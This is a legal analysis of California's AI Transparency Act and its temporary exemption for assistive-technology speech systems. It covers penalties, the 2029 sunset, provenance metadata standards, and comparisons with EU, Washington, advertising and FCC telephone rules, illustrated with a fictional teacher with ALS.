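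These are an advocacy group's allegations, and the group doesn't suggest in its complaint that Speechify claims the exemption, which legislators added to the bill almost four weeks later. If Speechify did claim it, the company's origins wouldn't help Studio qualify, because the exemption depends on the design of each system. A reading app designed for people with dyslexia would have a much better case. Companies may often make false claims this way, by using a true story about one product to justify an exemption for another.

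### What would a false claim cost?

Section 22757.3(d) forbids a covered provider to "falsely represent" that a GenAI system passes the exemption's design test. Section 22757.4.1, which expires with the exemption, sets the penalty at $50,000 per violation and makes each day a separate violation. The ordinary $5,000 penalty doesn't apply to the false statement, but it does apply to the missing marks, since a system that fails the design test was never exempt.

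Only the Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue. If they win, the company must also pay their reasonable legal costs and fees, which makes a case more affordable for a small city. The Act doesn't entitle a company that wins to recover its own costs and fees, so an honest company could defeat a lawsuit and still have a large legal bill.

If Harbour Audio makes its false claim every day in November 2026, the claim costs $1.5 million at one violation a day. Failing to mark the audio for 30 days could add $150,000, for a total of $1.65 million. If the company also stopped offering a verification tool, a prosecutor could ask for another $150,000.

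The total could be much higher, because the Act doesn't explain how to count several violations on the same day. For example, the claim might appear on both the company's website and its app store page. The marking duty applies to "any" qualifying content, so a prosecutor could also argue that each unmarked file is a violation.

| What the court counts over 30 days | Calculation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
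| One false claim a day | 30 × $50,000 | $1.5 million |
| The same claim in two places, counted separately | 60 × $50,000 | $3 million |
| One failure to mark a day | 30 × $5,000 | $150,000 |
| 1,000 unmarked files, counted separately | 1,000 × $5,000 | $5 million |

Under the last method, the ordinary penalty would exceed the special one for any busy service. The special penalty also has a small drafting error. In the enacted text on CalMatters, the daily rule applies while a provider is "in violation of this section", but that section contains only the penalty, while the ban is in another. A court would probably overlook the error, since the daily rule would otherwise have no effect.

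The amounts are fixed sums, not maximums, and the text has no provision for judges to consider a company's size or the harm it caused. A company could still argue that a very large total is an unconstitutional excessive fine.

### A company that says nothing

The special penalty is for false statements, but a company can use the exemption without making any statement. Harbour Audio could keep its app's name and stop marking the audio without telling anyone. It would then face the ordinary penalty for the missing marks but probably not the special one, because it would have made no statement. If a city attorney asked about the missing marks, the company would have to either admit the breach or claim the exemption. A false answer could bring the higher special penalty, since the ban isn't limited to statements made to customers.

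Some honest makers have to claim the exemption openly. A small company that wants an unmarked voice from a large developer has to explain why its app qualifies. A volunteer who adapts a speech model for people with cerebral palsy has to do the same when uploading it to a cautious hosting site. A statement like this carries the $50,000 penalty if it turns out to be wrong. The ban also applies only to covered providers, so it doesn't cover a shop that wrongly describes another company's app as assistive technology.

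Investigators would have trouble tracing a suspicious recording to its source. An unmarked clip might come from an exempt app, a company that is breaking the law or a model running on someone's home computer. Someone may also have removed the mark.

It is easier for an investigator to start with the product by buying a subscription, generating a clip and asking the company how to verify it, much as the Speechify testers opened accounts and tried the service. Anyone can check whether a voice service offers a verification tool without analysing a recording, and a service that offers none is either exempt or probably breaking the law. Proving what the company designed the system to do is harder, and may require internal plans as well as advertisements. An advocacy group can test the product, but it then has to persuade a public lawyer to prove what the system was designed to do.

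### Could the penalty frighten honest companies?

The ban on false claims doesn't expressly require the company to know its claim is false. Neighbouring rules do require knowledge: the Act punishes websites that "knowingly" host non-compliant models, and a provider has to act against a licensee only if it "knows" of a violation. Since legislators included this requirement in those rules, a court could conclude that they deliberately left it out here. The company would then face the same penalty for an honest mistake as for a lie. Its best reply is that "falsely" can imply an intention to deceive, and that a court should hesitate to impose such a large penalty without that intention.

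The maker of an eye-gaze speech device has little to worry about, because its product is plainly assistive. The risk is greater for a company whose app serves disabled people and a general market. Suppose a company designs a voice-cloning app for people with ALS, and video makers later become half of its customers. The company has three options:

- It can advertise the app as assistive technology and risk $50,000 a day.
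- It can leave the audio unmarked without explanation and risk $5,000 a day.
- It can mark the audio and avoid both risks.

A careful lawyer would probably recommend the third option, especially if marking is as cheap as Becker says. The company would lose little, but its customers with ALS would have a mark in everything they record, which the exemption was supposed to prevent. The size of the penalty and the vagueness of "primarily" make this choice more likely, but it is too early to know how many companies will make it.

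### Other ways to prevent abuse

Legislators tried and then dropped a limit on saving output, which would have taken voice messages away from honest users. Such a limit would make it harder to post a fake endorsement, but it wouldn't stop a scammer from playing a cloned voice into a phone. Companies may also enforce it poorly. The Consumer Federation of America alleges that people can get around the download restrictions on Speechify's free plan.

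Consumer Reports wants cloning companies to add a technical check that the speaker has consented. Such a check can prevent an unauthorised clone from being made, so it addresses the harm more directly than a mark does. It would also help against fraudsters who use a genuine speech app, to whom the penalty for false claims doesn't apply. But a person who has already lost their speech can't read a consent statement aloud. Sarah Ezekiel, whose voice was cloned from eight seconds of an old videotape, would have failed Descript's test. An assistive service would need another method, such as having a clinician confirm the person's identity.

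The state could instead exempt verified users, such as the people with permanent voice loss whose applications ElevenLabs already approves. This would help people with ALS who use general voice services and make it harder for a scammer to get an unmarked voice. But disabled people would have to prove a diagnosis to a company to speak without a mark. Some would object, since advocates sought an exemption partly to let people keep their disability private.

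Certification would put the burden on companies to show that their products qualify. An expert body could examine each product and decide, which would protect honest makers from guessing wrong and give hosting sites a list to rely on. But certification would cost money and take time, and a volunteer who gives away a speech model might not bother to apply. A company might need a new decision whenever it substantially changed its product. California would also have to choose the expert body.

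A simple public register would be cheaper. A company would name its system, describe its main function and declare that it qualifies, without waiting for approval. A company could no longer use the exemption without publicly claiming it, and a false entry would clearly be a false representation. Legislators could limit the $50,000 penalty to companies that knew their entry was false, so a volunteer who misread "primarily" would owe only the ordinary penalty for the missing marks.

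## What happens on 1 January 2029?

Assistive systems lose their exemption on 1 January 2029, and their makers take on the same duties as other producers of GenAI systems. From that day, the hidden mark in every provider's images, video and audio must also show whether the system is "designed to primarily function as assistive technology". The $50,000 penalty for falsely claiming that status ends at the same time. These changes are already in the statute and will take effect unless legislators amend the Act during the 2027–28 session. Senator Josh Becker said in August that California's laws would "continue evolving" with the technology, but his statement does not commit anyone to a particular change.

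### The end of the exemption

Makers of assistive systems will have to put a latent disclosure in what their systems create or alter, and either offer a free verification tool or send users to a third party's. The enacted text on CalMatters makes no exception for products already in use, so an eye-gaze speech device with a neural voice, sold in 2027, will need to mark its speech in 2029. If the maker can't update old devices, it could argue that marking their speech is not technically feasible. The marking duty has an exception for this, but the duty to provide a tool doesn't. On a literal reading, the maker would still have to offer a tool or send users to one, even if there were no marks to detect.

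The change may harm free software most. For example, a volunteer might adapt a speech model for people with cerebral palsy, upload it to a hosting site in 2027 and then stop maintaining it. From 2029, the site can no longer argue that the model is exempt. Unless someone updates the model to mark its output, the site will have to take it down once it knows the output is unmarked.

The rules on licensing and personal information will also apply, and neither fits the changeover well. A provider must tell a licensee about its obligations "when it provides the license". A company that licensed its speech model in 2028 was exempt then, and the text doesn't clearly require it to send a notice later. Read literally, the limit on demanding personal information would also stop voice-cloning apps from requiring recordings of their users. A court would probably reject that reading, because it would make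 voice cloning unlawful for general services as well.

### One message in December and one in January

The teacher with ALS from earlier sections uses Harbour Voice Bank, the fictional speech app built for people with her condition. On 12 December 2028 she types a message to her class, saves the speech as a sound file and emails it to a colleague. On 12 January 2029 she does this again with the same message. The table shows what the Act requires each file to carry, and what it would require if she had used Harbour Narrator, the same company's general narration app.

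| App and date | Provider, system and version, time, identifier, and "created" | Designed primarily as assistive technology? |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour Voice Bank, December 2028 | Not required | Not required |
| Harbour Voice Bank, January 2029 | Required | Yes |
| Harbour Narrator, December 2028 | Required | Not required |
| Harbour Narrator, January 2029 | Required | No |

The December message has no mark unless Harbour Audio chose to mark its files anyway. Software that analyzes only the sound might still classify the voice as synthetic. Posting the file in 2029 shouldn't change its status, because the marking duty is most naturally read as applying when a system makes the content. But if the teacher opens the file in the app in January and gives it a different voice, the app has altered it and must mark the new version.

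The colleague will hear no difference in the January message. To find the mark, he would have to upload the file to Harbour Audio's verification tool or open it in other software that reads the same format.

More people could learn about the mark if the teacher posted the message on a large platform. AB 853 lists facts that platforms must display clearly, and the new item for assistive technology (the assistive technology indicator) is not among them, although the list isn't exhaustive. A viewer who opened the full details would probably find the indicator there.

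### What would a listener learn from the indicator?

Disability Rights California had objected that labels make a person's own words look machine-made and reveal the speaker's disability. In June, Becker offered the indicator instead of an exemption. The indicator may make the words look less machine-made, but it reveals more about the disability.

The "yes" indicator beside the teacher's message describes only what the app is for. A viewer who sees it will probably guess, correctly, that the teacher wrote the words and software spoke them. But an app that describes films to blind people would also carry a "yes", even if software wrote the whole description. So would a speech app that offers complete replies for its user to choose from.

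The same viewer will probably guess that the teacher has a disability. The guess could be wrong, since her brother might have borrowed the app, but few people would think of that. The indicator is at least less specific than a name like "Harbour Voice Bank", because assistive technology also includes tools for people who are blind or deaf.

General voice services have the opposite problem. If the teacher speaks through Harbour Narrator, her file will be marked "no", which is accurate about the app and protects her privacy. But a viewer who knows that some files are marked "yes" may take the "no" as a sign that the voice isn't a disabled person's way of speaking. Before 2029, her file would have had no indicator to suggest this.

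Some recordings could carry both a "yes" and a "no". If the Spoken app counts as a covered provider and marks speech in an ElevenLabs voice, its indicator should read "yes" and ElevenLabs's should read "no". Both would be correct because each describes a different system, but a viewer would struggle to interpret them.

A "yes" might also help a fraudster by giving an innocent explanation for a synthetic voice. Someone who cloned a stranger's voice with a genuine speech app would get that explanation automatically. No rule requiring honest indicators could prevent this, because the indicator would be true.

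For recorded speech, this seems to do more harm than good. It reduces privacy for people who use purpose-built apps, and the correction is indirect and doesn't reach people who use general apps.

### Do the limits on personal information help?

Not much will probably happen on 1 January 2029. The indicator is the same for everyone who uses a given version of Harbour Voice Bank, so it appears to be system provenance data, which a verification tool must show, rather than personal information, which the tool must normally withhold.

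The teacher's lawyer could argue that the indicator, like the app's name, stops being anonymous once it is attached to a recording of the teacher. Personal information includes any data "capable of being associated with a person or household", according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *What Is “Personal Information”?*. If that argument succeeded, the tool could show the indicator only with her express consent.

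The argument probably fails here too, because tools would have to hide much of what the Act requires providers to disclose. A public post may be even harder to protect, because the agency notes in *A Mini-Guide to Making Sense of Personal Information* (2026) that posts people choose to share with the general public may not count as personal information.

The limits on what providers may keep give her some protection, since Harbour Audio couldn't build a list of disabled speakers from the files that people check with its tool. But those limits apply only to the provider. An employer could use its own software to read the marks in recorded job interviews, and the Act wouldn't restrict how it used that information, although discrimination law might.

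Marks are practical to read in bulk if they follow the specifications of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* explains that any system supporting the standard can read the data, and that the coalition's own study of possible harms acknowledges "inadvertent disclosure of sensitive information". The standard lets people redact some kinds of data, but Harbour Audio probably couldn't offer the teacher a button for removing the indicator, because the Act requires disclosures to be hard to remove.

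### Is there a standard way to record the indicator?

C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026), a guide published in July, does not yet describe a field for assistive technology. It does show how to record several other items that the Act requires, with fields for the time and the software's name and version, and separate codes for creating a file and for opening and editing an existing one. Developers can also add an "AI disclosure" with details of the model and how closely people were involved.

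Google (2026) published code written to match the current specification. It lists every field of the AI disclosure, and none is for assistive technology there either. The field for human involvement can be set to fully autonomous, prompt-guided or human-validated. None of these values distinguishes a teacher who typed every word from someone who asked a chatbot for a speech.

A separate field records what kind of source a file came from. California's rules rely heavily on this field, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label*. The field's values come from *Digital Source Type* (2024), a list kept by IPTC, a standards body for the news media. That list has no term for assistive technology either. The closest fit for the teacher's message is "Created using Generative AI", which would also fit a podcast that no human wrote or read aloud.

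These gaps are unsurprising, since the indicator became law only in September, in a single state. The delay that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recommended gives standards bodies just over two years to fill them.

Makers don't have to wait for them. The July guide suggests custom-named fields for extra information, so Harbour Audio could add one called "com.harbouraudio.assistive" and set it to "yes". But another company's software might ignore the field, or display it without being able to interpret it. A private field therefore fits the wording of the Act's rule on industry standards better than it serves the rule's purpose.

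A shared label would solve most of this. C2PA allows outside bodies to define labels for new kinds of statement in a provenance record, so a group of speech-device companies or a disability organisation could publish one and ask everyone to use it. General providers would need to use it too, because the Act requires every provider to convey "whether" its system is assistive. The provider of a large image generator, for example, will have to record a "no" in its files even if it has never had a disabled customer.

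The other option is for the mark to link to a permanent web page that gives the details of the file and states that Harbour Voice Bank is assistive technology. This needs no new field, and a casual viewer would have to follow the link to find out about the teacher's disability. It would do little to stop software that follows links automatically.

The indicator itself is a small job compared with the rest of the system around it. As C2PA (2025) explains, its specifications set requirements for the files, for the software that creates provenance records and for the software that checks them, but leave each company to decide how to build these. A speech app that has never marked anything would need to:

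- write a signed record whenever a user saves speech
- probably add a watermark
- provide a tool that reads both, or find a third party whose tool does

Google's code is free to reuse, which should help with the records. Offline devices are harder, because they would have to store a signing key safely or add the signature later.

### A ban without its own penalty

Section 22757.3(d), which bans falsely representing a system as assistive technology, has no end date. Section 22757.4.1, which sets the penalty for breaking that ban, is in force only until 1 January 2029. The Act's ordinary penalty won't apply after that, because section 22757.4(d) excludes violations of the ban, and that exclusion has no end date either. So from 2029, a company that advertises a general narration app as assistive technology will break the Act but owe no penalty under it for the false claim.

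Keeping a ban with no penalty looks more like an oversight than a deliberate choice. Legislators may have reasoned that the large penalty was meant to protect the exemption, and that there would be little to gain from the lie once every system had to mark its output. But that would be a reason to repeal the ban as well, or to let the ordinary penalty apply. A single clause ending the exclusion on the same day would fix the problem.

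Section 22757.3(a) requires Harbour Narrator's files to convey whether the app is designed primarily as assistive technology. A false "yes" doesn't do that, so it breaches the disclosure duty, and the ordinary $5,000 penalty still applies. Harbour Audio could argue that a false "yes" is also a false representation and that the exclusion therefore protects it. This argument should fail, because the exclusion covers violations of subdivision (d), and one act can violate two subdivisions. Otherwise a company could avoid the penalty for omitting the indicator by including a false one.

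The repeal may also make the large penalty a weaker deterrent before 2029. SB 1000 doesn't specify what happens to a case that is still pending when the repeal takes effect, such as one a city attorney files in October 2028 over a false claim. The company could argue that the court can no longer impose the penalty, and the city attorney could answer that the repeal applies only to later conduct. A company that expects the first argument to win has less reason to avoid making a false claim late in 2028.

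General consumer law could fill much of the gap. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and government lawyers can use it against companies that break other statutes. A false claim about an app would still break the Act's ban, and it would probably mislead buyers too. Section 22757.4(d) removes only the Act's ordinary penalty, and nothing in SB 1000 rules out a case under another law. Customers who paid for the app because they believed the claim might also be able to sue for their money back, which the Act doesn't let them do.

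## How do other disclosure rules treat assistive technology?

California's AI Transparency Act exempts tools based on what their makers designed them to do. Lawmakers could instead exempt certain uses, such as captioning an advertisement, or certain users, such as people who cannot speak. California's law on AI performers in advertisements exempts a use. A federal proposal on phone calls would exempt a user, but it appears to have stalled. The EU's AI Act and a new Washington State law have no disability exemption of any of these kinds, although Washington's law exempts all small systems. Of these exemptions, only the one in the AI Transparency Act has an end date.

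Suppose the teacher with ALS from earlier sections uses a clone of her own voice to book a clinic appointment by phone and then to give a talk in a video she posts. California requires no mark in the call or the video until 2029 if she uses Harbour Voice Bank, Harbour Audio's imagined speech app for people with ALS. If she uses the company's general narration app, Harbour Narrator, Harbour Audio has to mark the sound.

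### The EU's "assistive function"

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format. The duty began on 2 August 2026, a date that California's legislators chose to match. Article 50 exempts systems that perform an "assistive function for standard editing" and systems that don't substantially alter the user's input or its meaning.

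In this exception, "assistive" describes software that helps with routine editing, such as a spelling corrector, whether or not its users have a disability. The exception treats a spelling corrector for people with dyslexia the same as one for newspaper editors, and it doesn't cover a speech app, however severe the user's disability. California's nearest equivalent is its list of minor modifications.

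The exception for unaltered meaning seems more promising, but it probably doesn't cover the teacher's app. A lawyer could argue that the app preserves her meaning because it speaks the sentence she typed, but that argument would exempt almost all text-to-speech software from a duty that expressly covers synthetic audio. The case is stronger for an app that turns impaired speech into clear speech, because the user supplies speech and gets the same words back. The app still replaces most of the sound, though, and a regulator could well call that a substantial alteration.

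A code of practice explains how companies can comply with Article 50. The European Commission announced the final version on 10 June in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). According to the Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, independent experts prepared the code, and its first section sets out commitments on marking and detection for providers. Signing is voluntary, but Jones Day predicts in *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) that the code will become an important reference point for showing compliance.

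According to the law firm Reed Smith, the final version of the EU's guidance excludes several kinds of output from marking, including translations and "short outputs". Neither exclusion is about disability, but both could help some disabled people. A sign-language avatar's output is arguably a translation. If the exclusion for short outputs covers speech, much of what people say through a device in conversation would need no mark, though a recorded talk still would.

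Article 50 covers text, so it also applies to accessibility tools that California's marking duty doesn't cover. Live captions probably don't need a mark, since they only transcribe speech. A photo description that a model writes for a blind reader is new text, so it would need a mark unless it is short enough.

The EU's rules address accessibility for the people who receive disclosures. Article 50 requires AI disclosures to meet applicable accessibility requirements, so a blind viewer should be able to get the same notice as a sighted one. According to Reed Smith, the protective disclosure duties now cover systems "reasonably likely" to interact with vulnerable groups, not only systems intended for them. Disability Rights California was instead concerned about what other people would learn from a disclosure about a disabled speaker.

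The teacher could have a disclosure duty of her own in Europe. People who use AI in their work must disclose deepfakes, which the AI Act defines as AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble real people, things or events and would falsely appear authentic. Her voice clone resembles a real person, herself. It is debatable whether the clone falsely appears authentic, because she chose the words but never physically spoke them. The duty doesn't apply to a video for her family, since the AI Act excludes personal, non-professional use. A cautious school might ask her to add a visible label to a lecture she gives for work. California's Act puts no such duty on people who use a speech app.

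Article 50 requires that people be informed when they are interacting directly with an AI system, which plainly covers an automated receptionist. When the teacher calls the clinic and speaks through her app, the clinic is dealing with her, so this duty shouldn't apply. The duty to mark the audio still applies, as far as marking is technically feasible.

### Washington spares small makers

Washington has a similar but shorter law, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute House Bill 1170* (2026), which the governor signed on 24 March and which takes effect on 1 February 2027. It requires covered providers to put provenance data in the images, video and audio that their systems create or materially alter, "to the extent commercially and technically reasonable". The Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report* records that a committee removed the requirements for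 a detection tool and latent disclosures. The law still requires data that lets a user assess whether the provider's system made or altered the content. It doesn't specifically require the product's name, the detail most likely to reveal the teacher's disability under California's law.

Washington's HB 1170 has no exemption for assistive technology, but it probably doesn't cover most makers of specialised speech apps because it has the threshold of one million monthly users that California abolished. The Senate report describes the threshold as a million users within Washington, but the enacted text mentions the state only in saying where the system must be accessible. Users elsewhere therefore seem to count, which makes the threshold easier to cross.

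Washington protects a small maker better than California does. Harbour Audio doesn't have to decide whether Voice Bank is "primarily" assistive, and it can't be penalized for getting that wrong. The protection also has no end date. If neither state changes its law, Harbour Audio will have to mark Voice Bank's speech in California from 2029 but not in Washington.

The threshold is also a poor substitute for an exemption because it ignores what a system is for. A speech feature with two million users would have to mark its output even if every user had a speech disability. A general voice-cloning site with 900,000 users would have no obligations, even for clones made by scammers.

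Two other exclusions could help disabled people indirectly. The law doesn't apply to systems used solely for upscaling, noise reduction or compression, so a simple hearing tool is exempt whatever its size. It also doesn't apply to business-to-business uses, sales or licensing, an exemption that TechNet wanted in California and didn't get. If a large voice company licenses its model to a small speech-app maker, the voice company could argue that it has no duty for the resulting speech. The app maker would be below the threshold, so nobody would have to mark the speech. That argument might fail because the end users are consumers. It also wouldn't help someone who connects a personal account with a large voice service to a speech app.

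HB 1170 also requires government agencies to tell consumers when they are interacting with an AI system, even if it is obvious. The law has no exception for a state employee with ALS who answers public enquiries through a speech app, and a cautious agency might make her announce the AI at the start of every conversation. The better reading is that consumers are interacting with the employee, so no announcement is necessary.

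### Accessibility features in advertisements

California has already passed a disclosure law that exempts a use. GovBuddy's *SB 1050* (2026) reproduces the final text, which Governor Newsom approved on 16 September as Chapter 246. The law has no urgency clause or specified starting date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027. It will require advertisers to disclose clearly when an advertisement prominently includes a "synthetic performer", an AI-generated figure or voice that seems human but isn't recognisable as any real person.

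The law doesn't apply where the use of AI "solely involves the language translation of a human performer or other accessibility features". This is broadly the exception TechNet requested in June. The text doesn't define "accessibility features", but captions, audio description and sign language overlays easily qualify.

This exception doesn't depend on which software the advertiser uses. If a car company adds audio description to a commercial with Harbour Narrator, a general product, it doesn't have to disclose a synthetic performer. The AI Transparency Act still requires Harbour Audio to put a hidden mark in the same audio. The word "solely" limits the exception, so if the commercial also stars an AI-generated driver, the company has to disclose the driver.

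The teacher's talk isn't an advertisement, so SB 1050 doesn't affect it. If she posted a video advertising private lessons, the law probably still wouldn't cover her voice clone, because viewers could recognise the voice as hers. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026) describes another new law, SB 1111, that targets unauthorised digital replicas of people's voices and likenesses. That law shouldn't apply to her either, because she authorised her own replica.

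People who have never been able to speak are in a weaker position. A baker with cerebral palsy might narrate his own advertisement in a ready-made AI voice that isn't recognisable as anyone's. He would have to add wording such as "this performance features a synthetic performer", unless a court accepts that a voice for someone who cannot speak is an accessibility feature. The ordinary meaning of that term supports him. But the law's only example, translation, helps an audience understand a performer, and a court could limit the exception to features of that kind. The other wording that the law suggests, "no human performer is depicted", would be false if he appeared on screen.

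### Artificial voices on the telephone

The federal rules on phone calls come closest to what Disability Rights California was worried about. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, a law against nuisance calls, restricts calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) declared that AI-generated voices count as "artificial". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026), a caller who uses one generally needs the recipient's prior consent, and must identify themselves at the start and give a contact number. Someone who can only speak through an artificial voice could therefore break the law by phoning a new acquaintance's mobile without getting consent first.

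Six months later, the FCC proposed a solution. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) would exempt a call if it met three conditions:

- The caller has a speech or hearing disability.
- The caller is using technology "designed to facilitate" communication by people with such disabilities over the phone.
- The call contains no advertising or telemarketing.

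The FCC decided not to require proof of disability because it thought the requirement could be burdensome and invade privacy, and it had no grounds at that point to expect abuse. It also rejected a limit on the number of calls, because disabled people would have to keep count. But it asked the public whether scammers could exploit the exemption and how to stop them.

The same document would require callers who use AI voices to disclose this at the start of each call. The FCC explains that the exemption would free disabled callers from the consent and identification requirements, and suggests that it could free them from the new disclosure too. But the draft rule on opening announcements has no express exception for them. Without one, the teacher might not need permission to call but might still have to begin by announcing her AI voice.

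The FCC also considered excluding assistive technology from the definition of "artificial voice" altogether. EPIC, a privacy organisation, supported this in published comments. It would be simpler for disabled callers, but the FCC had earlier ruled that the law covers calls in which call-centre workers play recorded clips from a "soundboard", even though a live worker is on the line. A person who taps saved phrases on a speech device is doing something technically similar, so the FCC would have to explain why the law treats them differently.

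The FCC appears not to have adopted or withdrawn the proposal. The Congressional Research Service's May survey of robocall law mentions no disability exemption. The fact sheet in the FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), a draft order for its September meeting, deals mainly with how people withdraw consent and does not mention AI voices or disability. In October the FCC was considering a separate request from the Club for Growth, a conservative group, to let political organisations use artificial voices in unsolicited calls to mobile phones, according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026).

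The teacher's call to the clinic is probably lawful without an exemption. For businesses, the consent rule mainly covers calls to mobile phones, so it shouldn't apply to the clinic's ordinary landline. If a nurse gives the teacher a mobile number and asks her to call, the request is good evidence of consent. If the clinic phones her, the rule doesn't apply, because it covers only the person who makes the call.

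The Congressional Research Service would give her a broader defence. It says that a call in a cloned voice is legally a robocall only if the caller also uses an autodialer (equipment that stores or generates numbers and dials them). The FCC's September draft, however, counts any call with an artificial voice message as a robocall. The FCC's reading is safer to rely on because the FCC is the regulator and would have had little reason to propose its exemption if the narrower definition were right.

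Under Public.Law's *Public Utilities Code section 2874*, anyone in California who makes calls with an "automatic dialing-announcing device" must first speak in an "unrecorded, natural voice". The caller must ask whether the recipient agrees to hear a prerecorded message, and say whether the message uses an artificial voice. FindLaw's *California Code, Public Utilities Code* defines an artificial voice as one that AI has generated or significantly altered. The section has no exception for people who cannot speak.

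A live conversation through a speech app should fall outside this rule. The California Assembly's *AB 2905*, an analysis of the bill on artificial voices, explains that the rule covers only devices that can store or generate phone numbers and, alone or with other equipment, play a prerecorded message to the number called. The teacher composes her sentences during the call, so she isn't playing a prerecorded message in the ordinary sense. But a very literal reading of the definition could include a phone with a contact list connected to a speech app with saved phrases. She would then have to begin each call in a natural voice, which she doesn't have. A court would surely try to avoid that result, but a short exception for disabled callers would remove the doubt.

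### Exempting the tool, the use or the user

The table shows how each rule treats the teacher's call and video. For the two laws that aren't in effect yet, it shows how they will apply in 2027.

| Rule | Relevant exemption | End date | Call to the clinic | Posted video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's AI Transparency Act | Tools designed primarily as assistive technology | 1 January 2029 | Voice Bank exempt, Narrator must mark | Same as the call |
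| EU AI Act, Article 50 | None for disability | Not applicable | Both apps must mark, with a possible exclusion for short outputs | Both apps must mark, and she may need a visible label if it is for work |
| Washington's HB 1170 | Systems with one million monthly users or fewer | None | An app must mark only if it is above the threshold | Same as the call |
| California's SB 1050 | Accessibility features in advertisements | None | Does not apply | Does not apply unless it is an advertisement |
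| Current federal call rules | None for disability | Not applicable | Probably no consent needed for an office landline | Does not apply |
| FCC's 2024 proposal | Disabled callers using suitable technology | None proposed | Exempt with Voice Bank, probably with Narrator | Does not apply |
| California's automated call rule | None for disability | Not applicable | Probably does not apply to a live call | Does not apply |

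The FCC's proposal would protect the teacher better than California's Act if she speaks through Harbour Narrator. The FCC's test also depends on the technology, but it doesn't include the word "primarily", and the FCC's explanation refers to any person with a speech or hearing disability who uses "an AI or other technology" to communicate. A general app with a mode for people who cannot speak could plausibly qualify. She also wouldn't lose protection if Voice Bank became popular with video makers and a court decided it was no longer primarily assistive.

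For other people, the FCC's exemption is narrower than California's. It leaves out blind people who use generated audio, unless they also have a speech or hearing disability. It also excludes telemarketing, so it doesn't cover a disabled person who sells insurance by phone. California's exemption covers a purpose-built speech app even when its user is selling something.

An exemption for users works for phone calls because the duty falls on the caller. The teacher knows that she has a disability, so she can apply the exemption herself, and she needs proof only if someone challenges her. Under California's Act, the duty falls on Harbour Audio, which doesn't know whether the person typing has a disability. To exempt users, the company would have to make them prove a diagnosis or trust them to tick a box truthfully.

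California's exemption depends on the product rather than the user, so Harbour Audio makes one decision about Voice Bank. That decision covers every sentence the app speaks until the exemption ends or the product changes. A prosecutor can examine the product without learning anything about a customer's health. If the exemption depended on the user, the prosecutor would have to find out who made each unmarked recording.

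Harbour Audio would find an exemption for particular uses just as hard to apply. An advertiser knows whether it is adding audio description or generating an artificial actor, and anyone can watch the advertisement to check. But a voice app usually marks speech before anyone has decided how to use it, and the same sentence might end up in a private message, a lecture or a fraudulent advertisement. California could make the person who publishes the recording responsible for disclosure, as the EU does with deepfakes, but the teacher would then have to decide when her own voice needs a label.
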